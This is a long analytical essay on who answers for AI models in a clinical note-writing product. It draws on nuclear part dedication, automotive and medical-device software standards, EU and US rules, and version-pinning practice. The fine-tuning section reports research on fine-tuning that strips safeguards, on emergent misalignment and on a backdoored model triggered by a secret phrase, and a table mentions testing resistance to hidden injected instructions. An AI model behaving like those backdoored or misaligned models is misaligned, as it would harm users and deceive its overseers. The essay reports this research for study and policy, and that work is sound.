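Some parts of a reactor have to work for it to shut down safely or keep radioactive material contained. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls them "basic components", and their manufacturers normally follow a strict nuclear quality-assurance system. A plant can use an ordinary part instead if it first goes through a procedure called commercial-grade dedication. The rule is in Part 21 of the NRC's regulations, which eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* reproduces as of June 2026.

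The company dedicating the part first identifies the part's critical characteristics, the features that must be right for it to do its safety job. For a relay that starts an emergency pump, these might include the voltage at which it closes, how fast it closes and whether it stays closed in an earthquake, but would not include the colour of its casing. The company then verifies each characteristic and designates the relay as a basic component.

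The manufacturer, a specialist firm or the plant itself can do this work. Whichever does it becomes the "dedicating entity", which must report defects and keep records that the NRC can audit. If it discovers that a part departs from its technical requirements, it must determine within 60 days whether this could create a substantial safety hazard, or send the NRC an interim report. It must tell a senior officer about a reportable defect within five working days, and the officer must notify the NRC within two days after that. Suppliers of ordinary parts are exempt from these duties but may report defects voluntarily.

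In the petition that led to the current rule, an industry group argued that the company doing the dedication can identify the necessary characteristics "better than the manufacturer", according to a notice published by the US government's printing office. People who think the builder should answer for an AI product make much the same argument about builders.

The NRC's *Inspection of Commercial-Grade Dedication Programs*, a 2023 manual for its inspectors, describes four ways to verify a characteristic:

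| Method | What the company does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and inspections | Checks the part after delivery | A matching part number and a certificate are not enough |
| Survey of the supplier | Examines how the supplier controls the characteristics that matter | Cannot be the only evidence if the supplier's quality controls are undocumented or ineffective |
| Source verification | Watches manufacture or testing at the supplier's premises | Has to happen before the part ships |
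| Performance record | Studies how the part has performed elsewhere | Needs support from at least one other method |

The supplier has no general duty to disclose anything, and the buyer can conduct a survey or visit the factory only if the supplier allows it. If the buyer is satisfied with the supplier's controls, the purchase order should name the exact procedures and their revision numbers, which makes them contract terms. According to the manual, through dedication the buyer takes over many responsibilities for quality that used to be the supplier's.

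Part 21 excludes parts from this procedure if their defects can be found and corrected only through inspections during design and manufacture. The plant has to buy those parts from a manufacturer that follows the nuclear quality system.

Dedication was designed for mechanical and electrical parts, and it is harder to apply to software. In 1996 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) published a guideline for digital equipment, which the NRC endorsed in 1997, according to the NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Items for Use in Nuclear Power Plants* (2017). EPRI added a group of characteristics called "dependability", such as reliability and built-in quality, which testing and inspection alone typically cannot verify. Software does not wear out, so a fault that appears after ten years was there from the start. The buyer therefore has to examine how the supplier developed the software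 and how it has performed for other customers. EPRI expected many digital devices to need a combination of tests, a survey of the supplier and a performance record. It also told buyers to specify what a device must not do, including through functions the plant does not plan to use.

EPRI acknowledged that suppliers will probably do little extra work for nuclear plants, which are a small part of most suppliers' business. It also acknowledged that the buyer's checks can confirm a product's quality but can't improve it, so a buyer may be unable to dedicate a seriously flawed product however much it spends.

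Companies don't always follow their procedures well. NRC inspections in the early 1990s found weaknesses in how plants bought and dedicated parts, and the NRC and the industry have added guidance several times since.

The NRC may also soon watch suppliers less closely. In July 2026 it proposed Appendix T, an optional set of quality rules that would remove NRC oversight of suppliers "when appropriate" (the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*). Comments closed on August 31, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Plants using the new rules would probably have to rely more on their own checks.

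### Cars: a part with written assumptions

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics in cars. According to Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, it caused trouble for component makers at first because they often did not know how a carmaker would use their parts. The standard addresses this with the "safety element out of context", a part that its supplier develops for safety-related use without a particular vehicle in mind.

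Since the supplier does not know the vehicle, it writes down its assumptions about the vehicle. A chip company might assume that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it stops responding, and that the surrounding temperature will stay below 125°C. It designs and tests the chip on that basis. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists what should come with such a part, including the assumptions, the safety requirements, analyses of how the part can fail and a safety manual. The manual tells the carmaker how to integrate, configure and test the part.

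The carmaker, or another company that builds the chip into a larger system, then has to check that the assumptions hold. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a document from the chip supplier Microchip, makes the system integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling each one. If the car has no restart circuit, the carmaker must add one, ask for a different chip or show that the difference does not matter.

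When a carmaker and a supplier develop a part together, they sign a development interface agreement that sets out which company does each safety task, which documents they exchange and who manages safety on each side. Frese, Hatebur and colleagues (2018), whose lead author worked at Ford, discuss the agreement together with the carmaker's assessment of the supplier's safety work. The supply contract and the law, not this agreement, determine who pays if something goes wrong.

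The chip company did not know which car its chip would go into, but it knew it was making a safety-related part and followed the car industry's standard. The developer of the hosted general-purpose model, by contrast, followed no medical standard. ISO 26262 has a separate procedure, called qualification, for software written without the standard in mind. It requires the carmaker to have a definite version of the software, written requirements, a record of known faults, and tests against the requirements.

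A list of assumptions would still be useful for models. The developer could state that its model may fill in missing values and that any product using it for medical records must check numbers against their source. If the builder skipped the check, the builder would clearly be at fault. If the builder did the check and the model failed in a way the developer had ruled out, the developer would be at fault. Such a list is much more informative than a contract term that makes the customer responsible for all output.

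Developers could assume too much. Assuming that "a clinician verifies every output" would excuse almost any error, and OpenAI's terms for its healthcare product come close to doing so. A carmaker can look under the bonnet for the restart circuit, but a builder who can see doctors click "approve" can't see whether they read the note first. An assumption like this should count only if the builder can test it, for example by planting known errors in practice notes and counting how many the doctors catch.

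The car industry now has a document on AI as well, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which often comes before a full standard, and ISO lists it as due for revision. It covers AI in production vehicles, focuses on machine learning, and describes properties of an AI system that a company can use to argue convincingly that the risk is not unreasonable. According to the contents list of ISO's final draft, the company builds this argument by defining the range of inputs the system has to handle, limiting how often certain kinds of wrong output may occur, setting thresholds, and then gathering evidence from data and tests. The draft also has sections on the role of numerical targets and on challenges specific to testing machine learning.

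This approach suits the hospital's assistant quite well, since the builder could also define the visits it covers and set limits on invented doses. But the specification omits the part where the builder needs help, which is how AI outside the product is developed. It covers a trained model inside the vehicle, but for AI outside the vehicle it covers only interactions that can affect safety. If the model ran on a supplier's servers, the carmaker would have to deal with the effects of its errors, and the specification would give no rules for how the developer should build it.

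### Medical devices: software of unknown provenance

Medical devices are closest to the hospital example, and their software standard, IEC 62304, requires the least from the supplier. It classes a bought-in program as "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers both generally available software not developed for the device and older software without adequate development records.

The standard, as amended in 2015, requires the device maker to record the name, supplier and exact version of each SOUP item. If a software failure could injure someone, the maker must also specify what it needs the item to do, how well the item must do it, and what hardware and other software the item needs to run. If the item could contribute to a hazard, the maker must evaluate any list of known faults the supplier has published for that version. It also needs a procedure for handling upgrades and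 fixes.

A medical device maker can use software without seeing how the supplier wrote it, by designing the device so that a software failure does less harm. For example, an infusion pump can run on a commercial operating system if a separate circuit stops the pump whenever the dose goes too high.

The supplier has no duties under the standard, so if it publishes no list of faults, the device maker has nothing to review. Even a willing model developer would find such a list hard to write. A known bug in an operating system might appear whenever someone opens a certain type of file, but a model's error may come and go with small changes in wording. If the developer listed "sometimes invents a dose", the device maker would still have to find out how often that happens in its own product.

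In its guidance on off-the-shelf software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly recognises that a device maker gives up control over the software's development, but holds the maker responsible for the device's continued safety. The FDA's quality rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, do not apply to companies that only make components. A developer that sells a general-purpose model without promoting it for medical use therefore normally has no device for the FDA to review, but a company that builds the model into a diagnostic product does. If the product can connect to the internet, the company must generally give the FDA a list of the product's software components, including commercial ones.

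Generative models make this arrangement harder to apply. In November 2024, FDA staff consulted an advisory committee on devices that use them. One difficulty was that a device maker may know little about how another company trained the underlying model, and may not control later changes to it. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that applicants describe an AI device's model and data, report how well it works for different groups of patients, and plan how to monitor it after sale. The device maker has to get any information it lacks from the model's developer by contract.

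The hospital's assistant might fall outside these rules altogether. US law excludes some software from the definition of a medical device, including certain software for administration and patient records. It also excludes some software that makes recommendations to health professionals who can independently review the basis for them. The draft note could fall under one of these exclusions. It is less clear whether the patient's summary could, because the exclusion for recommendations does not cover advice to patients. The summary could wrongly tell a patient to stop taking a blood thinner, even if the builder never intended it to contain new advice.

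### Putting the hosted model through dedication

Nuclear dedication is the most demanding of these procedures for a part whose supplier followed no safety standard. The hospital's builder doesn't have to use it, but applying it to the hosted model shows which checks are realistic.

The builder begins with the model's safety function. The model has to turn a transcript into a draft note that includes every drug, dose and allergy mentioned and adds no medical facts of its own. The builder then considers how the model could fail and lists the characteristics that matter, including things the model must not do. A first attempt might look like this:

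| Critical characteristic | Best available evidence | Can the builder verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| The service is running the version the builder tested | The version name returned with each reply | Only if the developer's label is reliable |
| A dose that the doctor did not give stays blank | Acceptance test on recorded visits | Yes, up to a stated error rate |
| Every allergy mentioned reaches the note | Acceptance test that includes late and casual mentions | Yes, up to a stated error rate |
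| The note contains no finding that nobody mentioned | Doctors compare notes with recordings | Partly; the work is slow and doctors may disagree |
| The model ignores instructions hidden in text it reads | Testers try to trick it | Partly; they cannot try every wording |
| The developer finds, fixes and reports faults reliably | Survey of the developer | No, on the standard terms |

Testing works well for the second and third rows, with a specification and sample size like those worked out for the missing dose. For the last row, the builder would need to visit the developer and see how it handles reports of invented facts, whether it repeats old tests on new versions and who can approve a release. Under its standard terms, OpenAI offers an auditor's report on security, which does not cover those practices. A nuclear plant can screen out suppliers that refuse a survey, as EPRI recommends,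 but a small builder that did so might have no leading model to use.

Source verification doesn't help with a finished model, because the buyer cannot watch development that has already happened. EPRI made the same point about existing software. The developer could let a builder watch it test the next version, but it would hardly do this for thousands of customers.

The remaining source of evidence is the model's performance record. EPRI wanted operating history to be documented, sufficient, successful and relevant, with the same or a similar version doing a similar job. Hundreds of millions of people may have used the model, but using it for unrelated tasks such as planning holidays produces no record of how it handles missing doses.

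The builder could create a relevant record by running a trial. Suppose three hospitals each have 50 visits a day in which the doctor names a drug without a dose, and doctors correct four invented doses over 40 working days, or 6,000 visits. If doctors catch four out of five such errors, the likely total is five, or 1 in 1,200, which is within the sample specification's limit of 1 in 1,000. But because four is a small count, the trial rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only error rates above about 1 in 520. The four-in-five catch rate is also a guess until someone compares a sample of approved notes with the recordings.

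At this point a nuclear plant would probably have to reject the model, because the developer's handling of faults is a critical characteristic and the builder cannot verify it by any of the four methods. The hospital might reasonably accept less evidence, because a wrong note is less serious than a reactor accident and a doctor is supposed to read it. If the builder went ahead, it would record its tests, restrict the assistant to the kinds of visit it had tested, and take on the duty to investigate faults and warn all 400 hospitals. The builder would in effect be the dedicating entity, and the developer, like the supplier of an ordinary relay, would have no reporting duty under the scheme.

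### Characteristics that nobody thought to list

The builder's list can't be complete, which is a more basic problem than the weak evidence for some of its rows. A relay has one job and fairly few ways to fail at it, but the hosted model can write any sentence, so there is no natural limit to what the list would have to rule out. The model might record that a patient's lungs were clear when nobody listened to them, because notes of this type usually contain that line. It might turn "my brother is allergic to penicillin" into a penicillin allergy for the patient. Each of these errors is easy to test for once someone has thought of it. The row about unmentioned findings would catch the invented lung examination, but expert reviewers take a long time to apply such a broad rule.

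The builder can shorten the list by relying on the model for less. EPRI notes that an ordinary part inside a safety component needs no dedication if it does not affect the safety function. The builder could use ordinary software to copy every drug name, dose and allergy from the transcript into a separate box, next to the sentences they came from. The model would write only the rest of the note, and the software would remove any drug or dose that did not match the box. The builder could inspect and correct that software itself, so it could answer for the doses with some confidence.

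This works like the infusion pump's separate circuit, and it is probably the most useful idea AI builders could borrow from these industries. But ordinary software is worse than a model at understanding "the little white pill, same as before", so the box would sometimes be incomplete and the doctor would have more to fill in. It also does nothing about the lungs. The more a product's value depends on the model's judgement, the less the builder can move out of the model, so this approach could protect very little of an assistant that suggested diagnoses.

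### Samples and batches

Sampling also works differently for a model. An NRC inspector will accept tests on a sample of bolts if the supplier can show that the whole batch came from the same material and process at about the same time. Otherwise, the buyer may have to test every bolt. EPRI wrote in a separate guideline that the right amount of sampling "remained a recurring question" even for ordinary parts.

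The builder is sampling visits rather than copies of the model, and visits differ far more than bolts do, even though copies of one model version are more alike than any batch of bolts. A bolt that holds in a test is good evidence about the next bolt because both are the same steel, but a correct note about a sore knee is poor evidence about a visit in which a daughter interprets for her father and three people discuss his insulin. A random sample supports a claim about the hospitals and period it came from, and that claim weakens when the builder sells to a children's hospital or doctors start prescribing a new drug.

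The nuclear rules deal sensibly with part of this. When a plant buys a part that a specialist firm has dedicated, the paperwork must clearly state any restrictions on the part's use. The builder can likewise state that it has tested the assistant only on adult outpatient visits in English, and have the software refuse other visits. It would then have to test the assistant again before selling it to the children's hospital. Many software companies would find this slow, but the builder's promise would cover only what it had tested.

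### Sharing the work of acceptance

A full acceptance is expensive for one small builder, and it would be wasteful for 1,000 builders to repeat it on the same model. Nuclear plants share some of their acceptance work. Specialist firms dedicate parts for sale to several plants and take on the reporting duties, and groups of plants survey suppliers jointly. Under certain conditions, NRC inspectors also accept accreditation by recognised bodies in place of a survey for calibration and testing laboratories. An NRC advisory committee has discussed guidance on using independent safety certificates to support accepting commercial digital equipment.

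A similar firm could test hosted models for medical note-writing, survey their developers for all its customers and warn them about faults. A developer that ignores one builder might agree to a survey by a firm that represents 500 builders. The outside auditors that six companies agreed to hire by the end of 2026 could do some of this work, if the companies let them share their findings.

The NRC lets a buyer rely on someone else's survey only if it covers the characteristics that matter for the buyer's own use, so a general certificate of good management would not be enough. The hospital's builder would learn from a shared acceptance of the hosted model how often the model invents doses with standard instructions, but would still have to test the model with its own note template.

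### Replacement parts

Any acceptance, shared or not, applies to one version of the part. NRC inspectors treat a replacement as identical if it comes from the same supplier and its design, materials and manufacturing process have not changed, or if the plant bought it from that supplier at the same time as the original. Meeting the same industry standard is not enough to make a part identical. If there are differences, the plant has to evaluate whether they could affect the part's safety function, and it still has to verify the critical characteristics.

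A new version of a hosted model would almost never count as identical, even if it kept the old name and had better benchmark scores. The builder would have to go back to its list and repeat the tests, and it might have little time to do so. A plant can keep using old relays from its storeroom while it checks a redesigned one, but the builder cannot stock up on a hosted model. Once the developer withdraws the old version, the assistant has to run on the new one or stop running.

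## Who answers after a model has been fine-tuned or updated

A finished wall stays as the owner accepted it unless somebody alters it, and a building contractor's warranty excludes alterations the contractor did not make. An AI model can change after acceptance if a fine-tuner retrains it, as happened with the open-weight model behind the hospital's patient summaries, or if the developer of a hosted model changes or replaces it while customers are using it. The warranty exclusion suggests that whoever retrains a model should answer for the results. It doesn't help with updates, because the supplier makes them and the product's builder has to cope with them.

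### Harmless training data that weakened safeguards

Evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can damage safeguards goes back to 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Before and after the training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests of kinds that the developers' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received a 5, the most harmful rating.

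| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (instructions and answers) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (instructions and answers) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Each model went through the data only once. Adding 250 examples of safe behaviour to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, but adding 1,000 did no better, and the rate stayed far above the original 5.5 percent.

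Both models are long out of date, and the test measured obedience to harmful requests, not caution about prescriptions. The result still resembles what happened at the hospital, because in both cases the training examples looked fine and nobody meant to remove a safeguard.

Qi and colleagues also asked who would be liable if a fine-tuner removed a safeguard, by accident or on purpose, and someone was harmed. They thought it was unclear whether anyone would be liable under the law at the time, and noted that the retraining might break the causal link between the original developer and the harm. They thought a company that turns a general model into a tutor for schoolchildren should invest as much in safety as the original developer did, but few small fine-tuners could afford that.

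### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. They called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) says that secure code did not cause it, and neither did insecure code presented as teaching material. The model misbehaved in about 20 percent of its answers to eight questions that the researchers had picked to show the effect, but in only 6 percent on a list of 48 that they had fixed in advance.

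Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training each twice on insecure code and twice on secure code for comparison. Only two became misaligned in both insecure-code runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters (weights). Three more became misaligned in one of the two runs.

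The models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so the fine-tuner could often avoid misalignment by stopping early. In five of the seven runs that produced misaligned models, stopping in time kept at least 90 percent of the new skill. With medical training data, stopping early kept untruthfulness from spreading in 67 percent of cases.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link between a model's size and how much its behaviour worsened after fine-tuning. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. Scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, which has only 14 billion parameters, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral also lost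 some general ability, which may account for part of its score.

The two studies' results for insecure code alone are closer than they seem. All eight models in the second study, each with 70 billion parameters or fewer, scored zero on Betley's eight questions after training on insecure code. Much of the larger effect came from training on other data, such as incorrect advice.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same questions with good answers, and those models hardly changed. That is reassuring for the hospital's fine-tuner, as long as its summaries are accurate. But the tests, which cover eight behaviours, don't check whether a model refers patients to a clinician, so the fine-tuned model could pass them all and still have lost that safeguard, which the hospital needed.

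### What the fine-tuner could foresee and detect

Professional fine-tuners have had public warning since 2023 that retraining can weaken safeguards. The hospital's fine-tuner could not have predicted which safeguard would weaken, but the warning was reason enough to test for such damage. If it did not repeat the original model's safety tests, it is hard to see why the original developer should answer instead, unless that developer had hidden a known weakness.

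Broader damage is harder to find. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code scored zero on the usual eight questions but shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. Models trained on misleading mathematics answers also scored zero but shifted by 0.31 on deception. A fine-tuner that ran only the usual test would have missed both shifts.

Repairs can also seem more effective than they are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but it traces most of this effect to differences in answer length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three defences that developers use in production reduced misbehaviour, but particular triggers, including harmless prompts, still produced some. A dishonest fine-tuner could also hide damage. Qi and colleagues made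 a model that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2 percent of test requests, but to 63.3 percent when the requests contained a secret phrase. A builder that buys a retrained model can't rule this out by testing, so it needs a warranty from the fine-tuner as well.

A fine-tuner that retrains the hospital's model every quarter on new summaries has to test each version, since three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models went wrong in one run but not in the other. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes that fine-tuners state in advance how often their training procedure produces a model that fails its criteria. An auditor could check the claim by repeating the training, which takes minutes to hours of computing for procedures like those in the paper. But the auditor would need the training data, and a hospital may not be able to share its patients' summaries.

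Responsibility is less clear when the fine-tuning happens on the model developer's own servers. The customer uploads examples, and the developer runs the training and keeps the retrained model. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, the only training setting they could choose was the number of passes through the data. Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o's training early because they had no access to its intermediate versions. They had to use gentler training instead, which removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the new skill. The developer can test every retrained model before the customer uses it, and should share responsibility for damage that a standard safety test would have found. The customer should still answer for the examples it chose and for checks that only it knows to make.

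### The one-third guideline

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model but does not specify when a fine-tuner becomes one. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) suggested that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute (the amount of calculation) used to train the original.

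The Commission wanted to cover changes large enough to significantly affect what a model can do or the large-scale risks it poses. It chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models. The new provider's documentation only has to cover the modification and the data used for it. If the original was among the most powerful models, the new provider also takes on the heavier duties for "systemic risk", such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The guidelines are not legally binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that fine-tuners will become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

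The hospital's fine-tuner would not come close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original developer trained the open-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which models read text. The fine-tuner has 20,000 examples of about 2,500 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 150 million tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the number of tokens. The size is the same in both cases, so it cancels out:

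150 million ÷ 15 trillion = 1/100,000

The fine-tuner removed the safeguard with 20,000 examples, but it would need about 667 million examples, or 5 trillion tokens, to reach one third.

Suppose a second company trains the same model on 6 trillion tokens of Finnish and Estonian text, repeats every safety test and finds no damage. It becomes a provider because it used 40 percent as much compute as the original training, while the company whose model lost the safeguard does not.

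Compute is a poor measure of lost safety because it measures how much a model was trained, not what it learned. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 was still safe after about 1,000 examples, when it had learned 93 percent of the task, but became misaligned later in the same short run. Both versions were far below the one-third compute threshold. In tests by Qi and colleagues, deliberate attacks with 100 or fewer examples pushed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers above 85 percent.

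The Commission could fairly reply that it set the compute threshold to decide who has to write documentation. Whether a company has to pay an injured patient depends on other tests, such as whether it substantially modified the product. A separate part of the AI Act covers substantial changes to high-risk systems, regardless of the compute used. A fine-tuner might still cite the threshold as evidence that it made only a minor change, but a court should give that argument little weight.

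The guidelines also do not clearly define what an AI model is, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), so it is uncertain whether anyone has to answer to regulators for some modified models.

### Three ways to regulate fine-tuners

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" broadly, for anyone who modifies another company's model by fine-tuning it or adding software around it, so the term also covers many application builders.

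Governments could regulate companies that fine-tune models directly, for example by making them register or show that a change has not made the model too dangerous. A regulator could then act against the company that did the damage. But there are thousands of these companies, and many are small. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which allows customers to modify them, grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. Compliance could drive start-ups out of the market, and some fine-tuners would not have enough access to the model to find the damage.

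Governments could instead require the original developer to plan for modifications. The developer could test how well its safeguards work after retraining, restrict what customers may change, and warn them which changes are risky. This would involve far fewer companies, and several developers already do some of it. However, a developer can't predict every modification, and it can't monitor or restrict an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If the penalties were high, a developer might ban useful changes or keep customers' conversations longer than they would like.

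Finally, governments could keep the existing rules, publish voluntary guidance and clarify how negligence law applies to fine-tuners. This costs little and targets only harm that has already happened. But companies can ignore the guidance, courts move slowly, and an injured person may struggle to prove who was careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and with duties on original developers, while watching whether modified models cause enough harm to justify more. They found surprisingly few verified cases of such harm, perhaps because it is hard to trace an injury to a modification.

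One proposal would regulate downstream developers only if necessary, and then only those that modify a regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards significantly or have another reason to believe the change could create an unacceptable risk. The hospital's fine-tuner did not know it had removed anything, so only the second condition could apply to it. A warning from the original developer, such as "training on finished treatment plans may stop the model from referring patients to a clinician", would help meet that condition. Even then, the rules might not apply, because they are aimed at dangers much larger than one wrong summary. This approach is better than counting compute because it is based on what the fine-tuner did to the safeguards and what it had reason to know. It also makes the fine-tuner's responsibility depend partly on how candid the original developer has been.

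### Pinned versions and retirement dates

The one-third guideline does not apply when a developer changes its own model because, as the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out, the guidelines always count the original developer's later training as part of the same model. A builder therefore has to rely mostly on its contract and on the developer's published policies.

A builder that requests a hosted model by a general name, such as "GPT-4o", may get a different model from one month to the next, because the developer chooses which version to supply under that name. The main protection is version pinning, which means requesting a dated version. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, used the GPT-4o version of August 6, 2024.

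Pinning a model version works only until the developer retires it. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Microsoft promised the same for generally available OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service. Azure customers could move to each new default version, move only when their version expired, or refuse automatic upgrades. If they refused, their product stopped working on the retirement date.

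Sixty days gives the hospital's builder little time to test a new version and correct any faults. The acceptance test for missing doses takes pharmacists about 150 hours. One pharmacist reviewing for six hours a day would need 25 of the roughly 42 working days, leaving too little time to correct a fault and repeat the test. With two pharmacists, both rounds would take 25 working days in total, leaving about 17 for the correction. But the builder must also test other requirements, and it pays for all the testing. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allows customers only five business days to leave after an update that reduces the service.

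A new version of a model can break a product even when its answers are no worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on 50 simple programming problems. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Software that expected only code would fail on these marks, even though a person would ignore them.

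Pinning does not prevent every change, either, as Anthropic's customers found in 2025. From August 5, a fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests then made the problem more common, and it affected 16 percent of requests for that model in the worst hour, on August 31. A separate fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. Some of the affected requests came from other companies' products. Anthropic had not retrained the model or changed its version name, and its tests did not catch the faults promptly. Anthropic published an account of the faults in September.

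A builder could not have prevented this by choosing its version carefully. It might have noticed by sending the same few hundred test transcripts to the model every day and comparing the results. A builder that runs such tests should not have to bear the whole loss when its supplier changes something without telling it. The developer is better placed to prevent harm from faults like these. A promise to keep a pinned version's behaviour within agreed limits would give the builder recourse.

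### Change orders

Building contracts deal with changes more strictly. Under the American Institute of Architects form, the parties usually make changes through a change order, which the owner, contractor and architect all sign. It records the change in the work, any adjustment to the price and any extra time. The owner can also order a change before agreeing on the price, and the architect can order minor changes that affect neither price nor time. But the contractor cannot substitute materials or equipment, such as a different pump, without the owner's consent.

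The supplier of a hosted model decides on changes to it, and the builder using the model gets notice at best. Nobody adjusts the price to cover the builder's new tests, and the builder can refuse a change only by giving up the model.

Developers have a good reason not to ask for consent. Unlike a contractor, who has one owner to ask, a developer may have thousands of customers, and a single refusal could force it to keep running an old version indefinitely. Some changes are also too urgent to wait for consent, such as fixing a flaw that lets people trick the model into revealing patients' records. The architects' form has a similar exception, which lets the contractor act at its own discretion in an emergency that threatens people or property.

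A workable compromise would let the developer make emergency repairs at once and explain them afterwards. For other changes, the developer would have to describe what had changed and keep the old version available long enough for customers to test the new one. The builder would then answer for moving to the new version without testing it, or for staying on the old one after a warning that it was unsafe. The developer would answer for changes it made without notice. An open-weight model does not need this arrangement, because the builder decides when to replace its copy.

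The same problem arises between the builder and the hospital. Replacing the hosted model changes the hospital's product, so by the logic of a change order the builder should ask the hospital first. The AI Act requires less. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) considers a vendor that puts a newer general-purpose model into a high-risk system and significantly changes its accuracy. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends partly on whether the vendor's original assessment anticipated such updates. A vendor can therefore reduce the need for later reassessment by describing future changes broadly at the start.

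Even a well-planned update can cause problems in another company's product. In one of Schnurr's hypothetical cases, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's surgical risk, and the third uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward after surgery. The first vendor updates its system with data from more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows a plan the vendor declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward system may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it.

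On a building site, the contractor coordinates the trades and the architect sees every change order, so one of them should notice if a new pump doesn't suit the pipework. In Schnurr's hospital, nobody has either job unless the hospital hires one company to answer for all four systems. Otherwise, the hospital has to require each vendor to report every update, and it has to test the systems together itself.

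## How US government contracts have applied prime-contractor responsibility to AI

A single hospital has little power to make its vendors report every update or answer for one another's models. The US government buys on a much larger scale, and in 2026 it tried to write these duties into a standard contract clause, numbered 552.239-7001. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from, published two drafts of the clause and then a final version. The first draft made the prime contractor responsible for almost any company behind an AI product. GSA narrowed that rule over nearly seven months, after contractors complained that they could not control the models they were selling.

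### Three versions of one clause

GSA released the first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6 and the second on June 17. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts. GSA announced the final version on September 28. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026) and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a FedScoop news report, describe its terms.

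| | March draft | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Contracts for AI, including AI the contractor only uses to do the work | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental uses | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into it or comes out of it |
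| Suppliers covered | Anyone who directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses the AI | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers, each with its own flow-down clause | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Prime contractor's duty | To answer for each supplier's compliance | To exercise "due diligence" over suppliers | To use "best efforts" in choosing and overseeing them |
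| Notice of a change that weakens safeguards or accuracy | 7 days | 7 days, or as soon as practicable if the change is unplanned or a security emergency | 7 days |
| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure both | A duty to ensure both | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Cost of shutting the system down after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap that the contracting officer sets as a percentage of the contract's value | At most 25% of the affected order |

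### Responsibility for companies outside the contract

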